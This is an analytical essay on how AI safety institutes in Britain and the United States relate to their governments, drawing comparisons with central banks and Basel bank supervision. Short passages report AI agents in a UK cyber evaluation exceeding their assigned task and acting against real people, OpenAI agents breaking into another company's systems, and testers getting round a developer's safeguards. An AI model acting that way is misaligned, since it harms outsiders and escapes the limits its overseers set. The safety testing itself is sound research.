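Earlier American presidents had mostly left independent regulators out of the White House's review of new rules. In February 2025 President Trump ended that practice with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. These regulators must now send important draft rules to the White House budget office before publishing them, and consult White House staff about their priorities. They must also accept the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The budget office can compare their spending with the president's priorities and restrict it where the law allows.

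The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but expressly covers its supervision and regulation of banks. It therefore applies to the Fed's seven governors when they vote on bank capital rules, but not when they vote on interest rates. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court later tied the Fed's exemption from presidential control to monetary policy in much the same way.

A later president can revoke this executive order, and an agency that ignored it would not necessarily be violating an act of Congress. But since *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss most regulators who refuse to follow it.

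The order changed little for the AI institute, because its staff already took instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the institute had no binding rules for the White House to review.

### An informal line to the White House

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that officials at the US institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

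The account comes from two anonymous sources, so the evidence for it is modest. But it fits the October plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, and may describe the same arrangement.

An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal transfer. Congress can ask to see a written directive from the Commerce Secretary to the institute, but a telephone call asking for milder wording may leave no document. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though the story gives no example of this.

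A legally protected body can still face informal pressure. Before the 1972 election, President Nixon repeatedly urged the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low. Historians know the details from Nixon's recordings of his own conversations.

Supporters of the arrangement argue that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The British institute provides some evidence for this. It began as a prime minister's project, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its budget is several times larger.

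In the United States, the October plan would have the three officials report to Kratsios, who wants the institute to have more money, and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who reportedly told it to stop publishing. Congress has to approve any budget increase, but Cairncross was apparently able to halt the reports without a vote.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that works on some of the same subjects as the institute. It is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with companies and other groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White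 House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

According to TechRadar, the group's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and a review of how AI companies report breaches and hacks. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to develop recommendations, though the government may extend its work or transfer it elsewhere. None of its four leaders comes from NIST. The recommendations could strengthen the institute or move some of its work to another agency.

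Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon official presented model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. He feared this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Private auditors may also take on work that a government tester could do. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House to police themselves. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, 2026, in Czech) reports that they have since committed to setting up internal teams and hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee would judge whether the companies had kept the agreement, so the institute has no obvious part in enforcing it.

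### When the American institute stopped publishing

By the second week of June 2026, Cairncross and other officials had told the institute to stop publishing assessments of AI models, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The halt was to last while the government carried out Trump's 2 June executive order on AI testing. The institute continued to test models and share its work inside the government.

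That order required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Secrecy may not have been the only motive for the halt. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do work the institute was already doing, and saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross to gain more control over testing.

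CAISI published again on 17 July, when it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). Six days later, it and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. They updated that assessment on 12 August. The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, though this may be more accurate for the months after August.

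Both July assessments concerned Chinese models and used American ones only for comparison. If the institute continues this pattern, the public will learn about weaknesses in foreign systems but little about weaknesses in the American systems that more American companies and agencies use. The pattern may have an innocent explanation, since developers were releasing both Chinese models for anyone to download, whereas American companies often lend the institute unreleased models in confidence.

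Partners publish some of the institute's joint work. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous applications, which it developed with the institute. Scale also tested about 30 leading models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This is useful to other researchers, but it doesn't replace the government's own judgement of a particular model.

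### What Congress asked

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the halt on 30 June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions about it to August. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by his office, he asks them to allow publication "to the extent possible". He argues that publishing findings helps other researchers and makes businesses aware of insecure Chinese models. He accepts that the NSA should deal with serious security threats, but wants it to work with the institute.

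Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August to justify blocking the reports. He also asked about press reports that the institute's latest published assessments no longer included findings on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions and censor answers. Trump's AI Action Plan required the institute to study this and to publish the results where appropriate. A wish to protect American companies can't explain the omission, because the findings concerned their Chinese competitors.

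Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September. No reply to either letter appears to be public. Publication had support from both parties, but a letter from a member of Congress doesn't oblige an agency to publish anything.

### Central banks' duty to explain themselves

Central banks have much less freedom to stay silent than AI safety institutes. American law requires the Fed to report to Congress on monetary policy twice a year and its chair to testify. The Fed also publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. The Bank of England must publish minutes too, and its governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. The ECB's president answers questions in the European Parliament, normally four times a year.

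These duties hold unelected officials to account and also protect them from ministers. A minister who wanted to hide a central bank's views would have to either get the bank to break the law or change the law in public.

The Bank of England in the 1990s was closer to the position of an AI institute, because it could advise on interest rates but not set them. From late 1993 it could publish its quarterly *Inflation Report* without letting the Treasury edit it. In 1994 the Treasury began publishing the minutes of the monthly meetings between the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, and the Bank's governor, Eddie George. When George advised a rate rise in May 1995 and Clarke refused, the public could read both sides of the argument in the minutes, which came out about six weeks later.

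Clarke still prevailed, and many economists later thought he had been right, but he had to disagree with the Bank openly. An AI institute with the same freedom to publish could not stop a minister from approving a dangerous model, but it could make it much harder for the minister to claim that nobody had warned them. Neither the British nor the American institute has a legal duty to publish, and the working text of H.R. 9363 would not create one.

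### Why bank examinations stay secret

Bank supervisors keep much of their most important work secret. American examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5 on features such as its capital and management, and the bank may not disclose its rating. If a rating of 4 leaked, depositors might withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered. Bankers may also admit problems more readily when they know the examiner won't publish them. An agency can therefore be independent without publishing everything, and an AI institute has similar reasons to withhold a method of getting past a model's safeguards.

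A bank supervisor can act on a secret finding, for example by ordering a weak bank to raise capital without telling the public why. Apart from publishing, an AI institute that finds a weakness can only tell the developer and other officials, so it loses most of its means of pressing them to act if it cannot publish.

Supervisors' secrecy also has limits. Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed published a review, along with examination documents it would normally have kept confidential. In the review, the Fed disclosed 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the bank and criticised its own staff for acting too slowly. Supervisors who know such a review may follow a failure have a reason to work carefully even while their work is secret.

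### A testing framework nobody outside can read

Bank examiners' reports are confidential, but the rules they apply are public. The White House has kept even its rules for AI testing secret. The June order called for a voluntary framework for testing new models. CBS News reported that officials finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September.

Five Democratic senators had already asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models. They warned that a "black-box" process could lead customers to choose Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued over the framework, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but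 the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of the framework may need to stay secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass them, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that governments need tests that models have never seen. That justifies hiding the questions, but not the whole procedure. Each year the Fed publishes the hypothetical recession it uses to test large banks and each bank's results, but keeps its examiners' reports on those banks confidential. The White House could similarly publish who tests a model, which models qualify and what happens after a bad result.

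## Place inside a ministry, influence and access to company models

Ministers can redirect, underfund or silence an institute that sits inside their department. But the same closeness to power may explain how the British and American institutes were able to test unreleased models.

### The case for ministerial embedding

A new institute has no reputation and usually no legal powers, but inside a department it can rely on a minister's reputation and powers. An interested minister can find money without waiting for Parliament to create a new public body. Staff can get security clearances and work with the intelligence agencies on weapons risks. Officials in other departments pay attention because the findings may reach the prime minister. Company chiefs who might ignore a technical agency will meet a head of government.

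Speed may matter most in this field. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments keeps her up at night.

### The British institute under Sunak

The British institute's early history supports much of this argument. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute, before the taskforce had a chair. Ian Hogarth, who later became chair, reported directly to Sunak as well as to the Technology Secretary. By September the taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser.

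Access to models came more slowly. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and less than three weeks later he announced that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release. That June, about a year after Sunak's announcement, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

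The prime minister's attention therefore secured a promise within weeks, but the companies took much longer to keep it. During that year the institute hired researchers who had worked at those companies, and it developed tests that the companies might find useful. This expertise may have mattered as much as Sunak's backing.

The institute's access to models grew after Sunak lost the election in July 2024, which suggests that it didn't depend on him personally. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, the AI minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). Labour ministers also supported the institute, so this doesn't show that it could have managed without any minister's support.

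Personal ties between politicians and companies can also create conflicts of interest. In 2025 Sunak asked ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, for advice on becoming a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, according to the committee's letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025). Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a government research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government in September 2026 how it had assessed that conflict. There is no public evidence that either man's role affected the institute's testing.

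### The American agreements of August 2024

The US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. They also provided for joint research and for feedback to the companies on safety, in collaboration with the UK institute.

The institute had not gained much money from being in the Commerce Department. Even in 2026 it had only about $15 million, according to Transformer. That figure combines the institute's yearly $10 million from Congress with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

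Political backing probably helped more with the companies. President Biden had made AI safety a priority, and his 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. But the companies had other reasons to cooperate. In the same week as the agreements, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on large developers. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set such rules. That position was easier to defend if federal testing already existed.

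Similarly, in May 2026 the institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a day after news organisations reported that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies must have begun negotiating before those reports appeared, so the timing is only weak evidence of their motives. Still, companies may volunteer more readily when they expect governments to compel them otherwise.

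The 2024 agreements outlasted Biden's executive order. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both agreements were "ongoing" in an updated form. That month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed details of the three newer agreements from its website without explanation, making it harder for outsiders to check what the companies had promised.

### Influence on releases

Access to a model doesn't give an institute a say in its release. The best-documented influence of both institutes is on the safeguards companies build around their models. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent was working on, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after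 government testers found a way around them.

Neither institute is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. When the American government restricted releases in June 2026, officials outside the institutes made the decisions. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

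According to Transformer, the US institute had only a peripheral part in that decision and in the export controls on Anthropic's models the same month, even though it belonged to the Commerce Department, which formally imposed the controls. The institute's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, and he held technical meetings with the company. The Treasury Secretary, the president's chief of staff and several business leaders were among those competing to influence the outcome.

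### Influence on government policy

The British institute has had more influence inside its government. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, had helped review the network's security design.

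The NCSC responded to the results by warning British organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems they couldn't monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Its deputy technology chief acknowledged that none of the advice was new, though the tests made it more urgent. He also cautioned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network.

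This is good evidence that officials listen to the institute, but ministers have been less willing to give it powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would put the institute on a statutory footing with powers of its own. Clark, a junior technology minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October 2026 the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Its staff may really prefer voluntary standards, but as civil servants they could hardly campaign for powers that their ministers did not want them to have.

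### Access without a ministry

Private evaluators had access to unreleased models before either institute existed. In early 2023 OpenAI let a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test GPT-4 for signs that it could copy itself or acquire resources. The team could not retrain the model for its tests and did not see the final version. It later became METR, an independent evaluator.

OpenAI offered much more access in November 2026, when it signed agreements with the private evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and models at different stages of development, and talk to the engineers responsible, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

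Evaluators therefore do not need a place in a ministry to get access. The two institutes and METR all employed people the companies already knew and trusted. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, founded the Alignment Research Center and later became the US institute's head of AI safety. But government pressure may matter for private evaluators too. OpenAI said the November agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord it had signed in September. That summer it had also disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, so it had its own reasons to reassure the public.

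Bank supervisors have a legal right to information, whether or not they sit under a ministry. Examiners from both the OCC and the FDIC can inspect a bank's records and question its staff, and the bank can't refuse on the grounds that it dislikes the examiner or the government.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the company's documents don't show whether it is complying or if the model may pose serious risks across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company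 to restrict or withdraw a model.

| Body | Position | Basis of access | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Government department | Voluntary agreements | No legal penalty |
| US institute | Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | No legal penalty |
| METR | Private non-profit | Agreement with the company | No legal penalty |
| OCC | Treasury bureau | Statute | Fines and enforcement orders |
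| FDIC | Agency without a ministry above it | Statute | Fines and enforcement orders |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Fines; the Commission can restrict the model |

In this small group, the right to demand access depends on legislation, and bodies both inside and outside ministries have it. Being inside a ministry may still help an institute that lacks this right, as it helped the British institute get its first promises of access. It is too early to tell how well the EU's enforcement powers work against a company that resists.

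### The American restrictions of summer 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*. The British institute had tested them before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a House of Lords debate four days after the order.

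Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, The Business Times reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The government later lifted the order altogether, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. In July the House of Commons science committee warned that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, MLex reported.

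That month Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, he moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake because it would make technology policy harder to coordinate. The safety institute may have gained from moving closer to the prime minister, but it had no say in losing its host department.

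By August the White House was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but the report's sources disagreed.

### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations on 1 September but did not give it to the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the refusal raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

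The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that the institute still tested models representing "industry-wide capability jumps" and had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Mint reported.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to Reuters, the White House wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

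A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American testers had already finished testing the model or the policy had exceptions.

The request likely also explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but this is unproven. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states it as fact. But Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Some British officials suspected an American request but had no confirmation, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

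On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the testing of a Google model did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing theirs.

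The institute had also paused some testing itself. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and taken action against real people. It stopped its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it was ready to resume most evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The October resumption therefore had at least two causes.

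The Zero Energy results in December are clearer evidence that the institute could test OpenAI's newer models. It planned to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). No one has publicly confirmed that the institute received Mythos 5.1.

### Whether an independent institute would have fared better

Independence from British ministers would probably not have secured Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic's limit would have excluded a British university or statutory agency too.

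An independent institute might even have waited longer. Narayan lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. An agency without a minister would have had to rely on its contacts in Washington, and its closest partner there, the US institute, had little influence over the White House. This is some of the best evidence for placing an institute inside a ministry, but the claim that lobbying worked favours the minister who did it. The White House might also have reversed its decision because its own reviewers had caught up.

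The British institute's place inside a ministry could have made the American government more cautious. The institute works with the Ministry of Defence, and its previous director came from GCHQ. American officials who feared that a foreign government might learn of flaws in American systems might have trusted a more independent body. But that body's staff would still need security clearances to test for weapons risks. This is possible, as Britain's nuclear safety regulator is a statutory body outside any ministry and has inspectors with clearances.

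An independent institute could have been more open about the refusal. The public learned of it from a newspaper about a week after the release, and The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed whether the institute had lost access more widely. Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that his House of Commons committee had asked the institute for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for a reply. An institute with its own duty to report could announce, on the day of each major release, whether it had tested the model, so that customers would know.

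### What a legal right of access could secure

When asked how long the American policy change would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A British statute could make access less dependent on such understandings by requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. This would work best for models on general sale and would be harder to apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain.

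The EU's AI Act has a similar limit because it covers models that companies put on the EU market. During the June export controls, the Commission warned that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. The Commission could not make the American government lift the controls.

A company facing contradictory orders from the British and American governments would probably obey the American one, because breaking US export controls can be a crime. But the September request was apparently informal. If the company had a legal duty to the British institute, it could have replied that it needed a binding order before it could refuse the institute. The White House would then have had to issue and defend such an order, or let the testing go ahead. A British law could therefore have made it harder, though not impossible,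 for the White House to block the testing.

In financial regulation, one American law did change a foreign government's behaviour. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies whose shares traded in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in those shares after three years without inspections. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and in December the inspectors reported that they had full access.

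Britain has less to bargain with. Losing the American stock market would have been very costly for those Chinese companies, whereas an American AI company could probably manage without British customers for a while. A ban would also immediately hurt British businesses that used the company's models, so ministers who had threatened one might not carry it out. Companies could anticipate this, which is the time inconsistency problem again. Congress dealt with that problem by making the trading ban automatic. Britain could do the same, or give the decision to an independent body that cares more about testing than ministers do. Independence would then help the institute get access to models, but only because Parliament had first created the power to ban them from the British market.

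## How bank supervisors make and keep informal international agreements

The Basel Committee has a regular procedure for making international agreements on bank rules, and elected politicians can influence every stage of it.

### The leverage ratio, from draft to review

Most capital rules weight each asset by its risk, so a bank needs less capital for a government bond than for a business loan. Banks can exploit this by buying assets whose official weights are too low. The largest banks also estimate some risks with their own models, which may be wrong. The leverage ratio is a cruder backstop that compares a bank's core capital with its total exposures, regardless of their risk. The international minimum is 3%, so a bank with $100 billion of loans, bonds and other exposures needs at least $3 billion of core capital.

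Officials from the member agencies draft the Basel Committee's standards in working groups. Under its charter, the Committee decides by consensus (Basel Committee, 2018), so one determined member can hold up a text. Each member sends a senior official with the authority to commit the institution. The Committee must also consult the public, normally for 90 days.

Consultation can change a standard. In October 2018 the Basel Committee (2018) asked for views on its rule for derivatives that a bank handles at a clearing house for a client. Banks had complained that the rule didn't let them fully deduct the client's collateral when they calculated their exposure, which made the service expensive. The Committee relaxed the rule in 2019.

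The Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision oversees the Committee and endorses its major decisions. Its endorsement commits the heads of the agencies as well as the officials who negotiated the text. In December 2017 the group agreed on the final part of Basel III, the package of rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. That part included an additional leverage requirement for the largest global banks, according to A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026).

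Each country then has to write the standard into its own rules. In October 2026 the Reserve Bank of India revised its leverage rules to match the 2017 standard, as Business Standard's *RBI revises bank leverage ratio norms, new framework effective April 2027* (2026) reported. It set the minimum at 4% for the banks most important to the Indian economy and 3.5% for others, both above the Basel figure. Indian banks asked for more time and a more lenient way of calculating derivatives. The Reserve Bank refused both requests, according to Mint's *RBI rolls out tighter capital adequacy norms for banks from April 2027*. Garriga doesn't count India's central bank as legally independent, so a supervisor evidently doesn't need legal independence to refuse its banks' requests.

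Finally, experts from other countries compare the new rules with the Basel text and talk to local officials and banks. The Committee then decides the grade. It decided Indonesia's at a meeting in Santiago in 2016, according to *Basel Committee Finds Indonesia Has Excellent Banking Regulations* (2016), a press release from OJK, the Indonesian supervisor. The Committee plans to publish its review of India's leverage ratio in the last quarter of 2027, about ten years after the governors endorsed the standard.

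### Where politicians can intervene

| Step | Who decides | What elected politicians can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the text | Officials on the Committee, by consensus | Set the agenda through the G20; instruct officials whose agencies sit under a ministry |
| Endorsement | Central bank governors and heads of supervision | Choose who holds these posts; ask for progress reports |
| Adoption at home | Supervisor, government or legislature, depending on the country | Write the rules, delay them or put pressure on the supervisor |
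| Peer review | Foreign experts and the Committee | Change the rules in response, or ignore the grade |

Politicians in the G20, a forum of major economies, asked for Basel III and checked that supervisors carried it out. In 2009, G20 leaders promised that stronger international capital rules would be ready by the end of 2010. In October 2012, the Basel Committee (2012) published a progress report for G20 finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Mexico City.

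National authorities have the most power at the adoption stage, because a Basel standard doesn't bind any bank until a country adopts it. Countries often delay. Banks were due to start applying the final Basel III rules in January 2022, but central bank governors and heads of supervision moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The Basel Committee reported that by the end of September 2026, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published all these rules, but only 47% had put all of them into effect. Britain postponed most of its version to January 2027 while it waited to see what the United States would do with its own revised proposal. Nearly every member has announced a start date no later than April 2027, so they are keeping the agreement, but many are years late.

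### The case for shielding

A capital standard costs banks money immediately. Its main benefit is preventing a crisis that may be years away, and voters may never notice that it was prevented. A government facing an election therefore has a reason to go easy on its banks, especially if it suspects that other governments will do the same. An independent supervisor has less reason to do this, because it gets less credit for a lending boom, takes more of the blame for a bank failure and will still be in office after the vote. Foreign supervisors know this, so they can trust it to enforce the standard and can enforce the standard themselves.

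*A New World Order* (Slaughter, 2004) describes a world governed largely through transgovernmental networks of regulators, courts and other national institutions. Officials who meet repeatedly acquire reputations with one another, and a supervisor who weakens an agreed rule must face those colleagues at the next meeting. Slaughter's theory doesn't depend on protecting officials from elections, but such protection complements it. A good reputation abroad matters more to officials who expect to stay in their posts, and they can act on it only if ministers let them.

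If this explanation is right, countries with better-protected supervisors should adopt Basel standards more faithfully, and departures should come mainly from steps that politicians control.

### The 1988 Accord

The Committee's first capital standard is a difficult case for the shielding explanation, because an elected legislature helped start it. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could no longer make its debt payments. The largest American banks had lent developing countries more than their entire capital, so a wave of defaults could have bankrupted them. The Reagan administration asked Congress for $8.4 billion for the IMF, which was lending to the debtor countries. Many members of Congress saw this as a rescue for reckless banks and wanted stricter supervision in return.

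The result was the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which required American regulators to set minimum capital levels and directed the Federal Reserve's chair and the Treasury Secretary to encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital. American banks objected that they would lose business under higher requirements at home, particularly to Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital. An international standard would address this objection because it would also apply to their foreign competitors.

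Talks in Basel moved slowly until January 1987, when American and British regulators published a joint proposal. Japan joined them later that year. The Committee published a common text in December, and the central bank governors of the Group of Ten endorsed it in July 1988. Under it, international banks would need capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets from the end of 1992. Business loans counted in full, so $100 million of loans required $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so the same amount required $4 million. Loans to the governments of rich countries required no capital.

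Bank supervisors in two of the three countries that had shaped the Accord had little of the independence that is supposed to explain it. The Bank of England scored only 0.27 for legal independence in the 1980s, and Japan's Ministry of Finance supervised Japanese banks directly. Japan still wrote the Accord into its rules, but it applied them leniently. During the 1990s the ministry let banks understate their bad loans, which made them look better capitalised than they were.

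### Domestic pressure and powerful states

Singer's explanation in *Capital Rules* (2004) fits the American side of this story better. He argues that regulators fear the legislature, which may intervene if banks fail or lose business to foreign rivals. Strict rules make failures less likely but lost business more likely. When a crisis or new foreign competition means that domestic rules alone cannot prevent both, regulators look for an international standard. American regulators faced both problems after 1982. In Singer's account, supervisors seek agreements because politicians can punish them, which is almost the opposite of the shielding explanation.

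Other scholars emphasise power. *Regulatory Networks* (Newman and Zaring, 2013), a survey, notes that international relations research has paid particular attention to who wields power within these networks. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about the debt crisis without making American banks bear the full cost. An international standard moved some of that cost to Japanese banks. The joint proposal put pressure on Japan because its banks needed access to New York and London, where the American and British governments could have applied the new standard to them. But Japan won a valuable concession that let its banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares towards the less strict half of their capital.

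Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that the dominant financial centres write rules to suit themselves. Other countries copy these rules when investors reward them for it, and may come under pressure if they don't. This helps to explain why countries outside the Committee adopt its standards too, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes. Their supervisors can't be doing so to keep a promise, because those countries made none in Basel.

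In *The European Regulatory State and Global Public Policy*, Bach and Newman (2007) argue that to have influence, a country needs not only a large market but also regulators with expertise, a clear remit and the authority to punish companies that disobey. A regulator can have all three and still take instructions from a minister, so this is a theory about regulators' powers rather than their independence.

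Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, doubts that such networks can do as much as Slaughter hopes. He argues that regulators answer to people at home and will not seriously harm those people's interests to help foreign colleagues. Networks can solve coordination problems, such as choosing a common format for reports, where nobody gains by using a different one. They are much less effective when an agreement would hurt one country's banks or when each country would gain by cheating.

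Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defends networks with a list of achievements that includes bank capital standards. Those standards are a fair counterexample, because they impose costs and each country could gain by cheating. But American power helped produce the 1988 Accord, and members negotiate the standards by consensus, which may exclude the rules that any of them would find hardest to obey.

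Verdier was writing before the Committee began its current peer reviews, which give members a way to detect cheating. The only penalty for cheating is still embarrassment. Some members complained that the assessments were too mechanical, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*.

### Review grades and ministerial control

The reviews allow comparisons between countries whose supervisors have different amounts of protection. By December 2014 the Committee had graded the capital rules of nine jurisdictions. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out that all were "compliant" except the United States and the EU.

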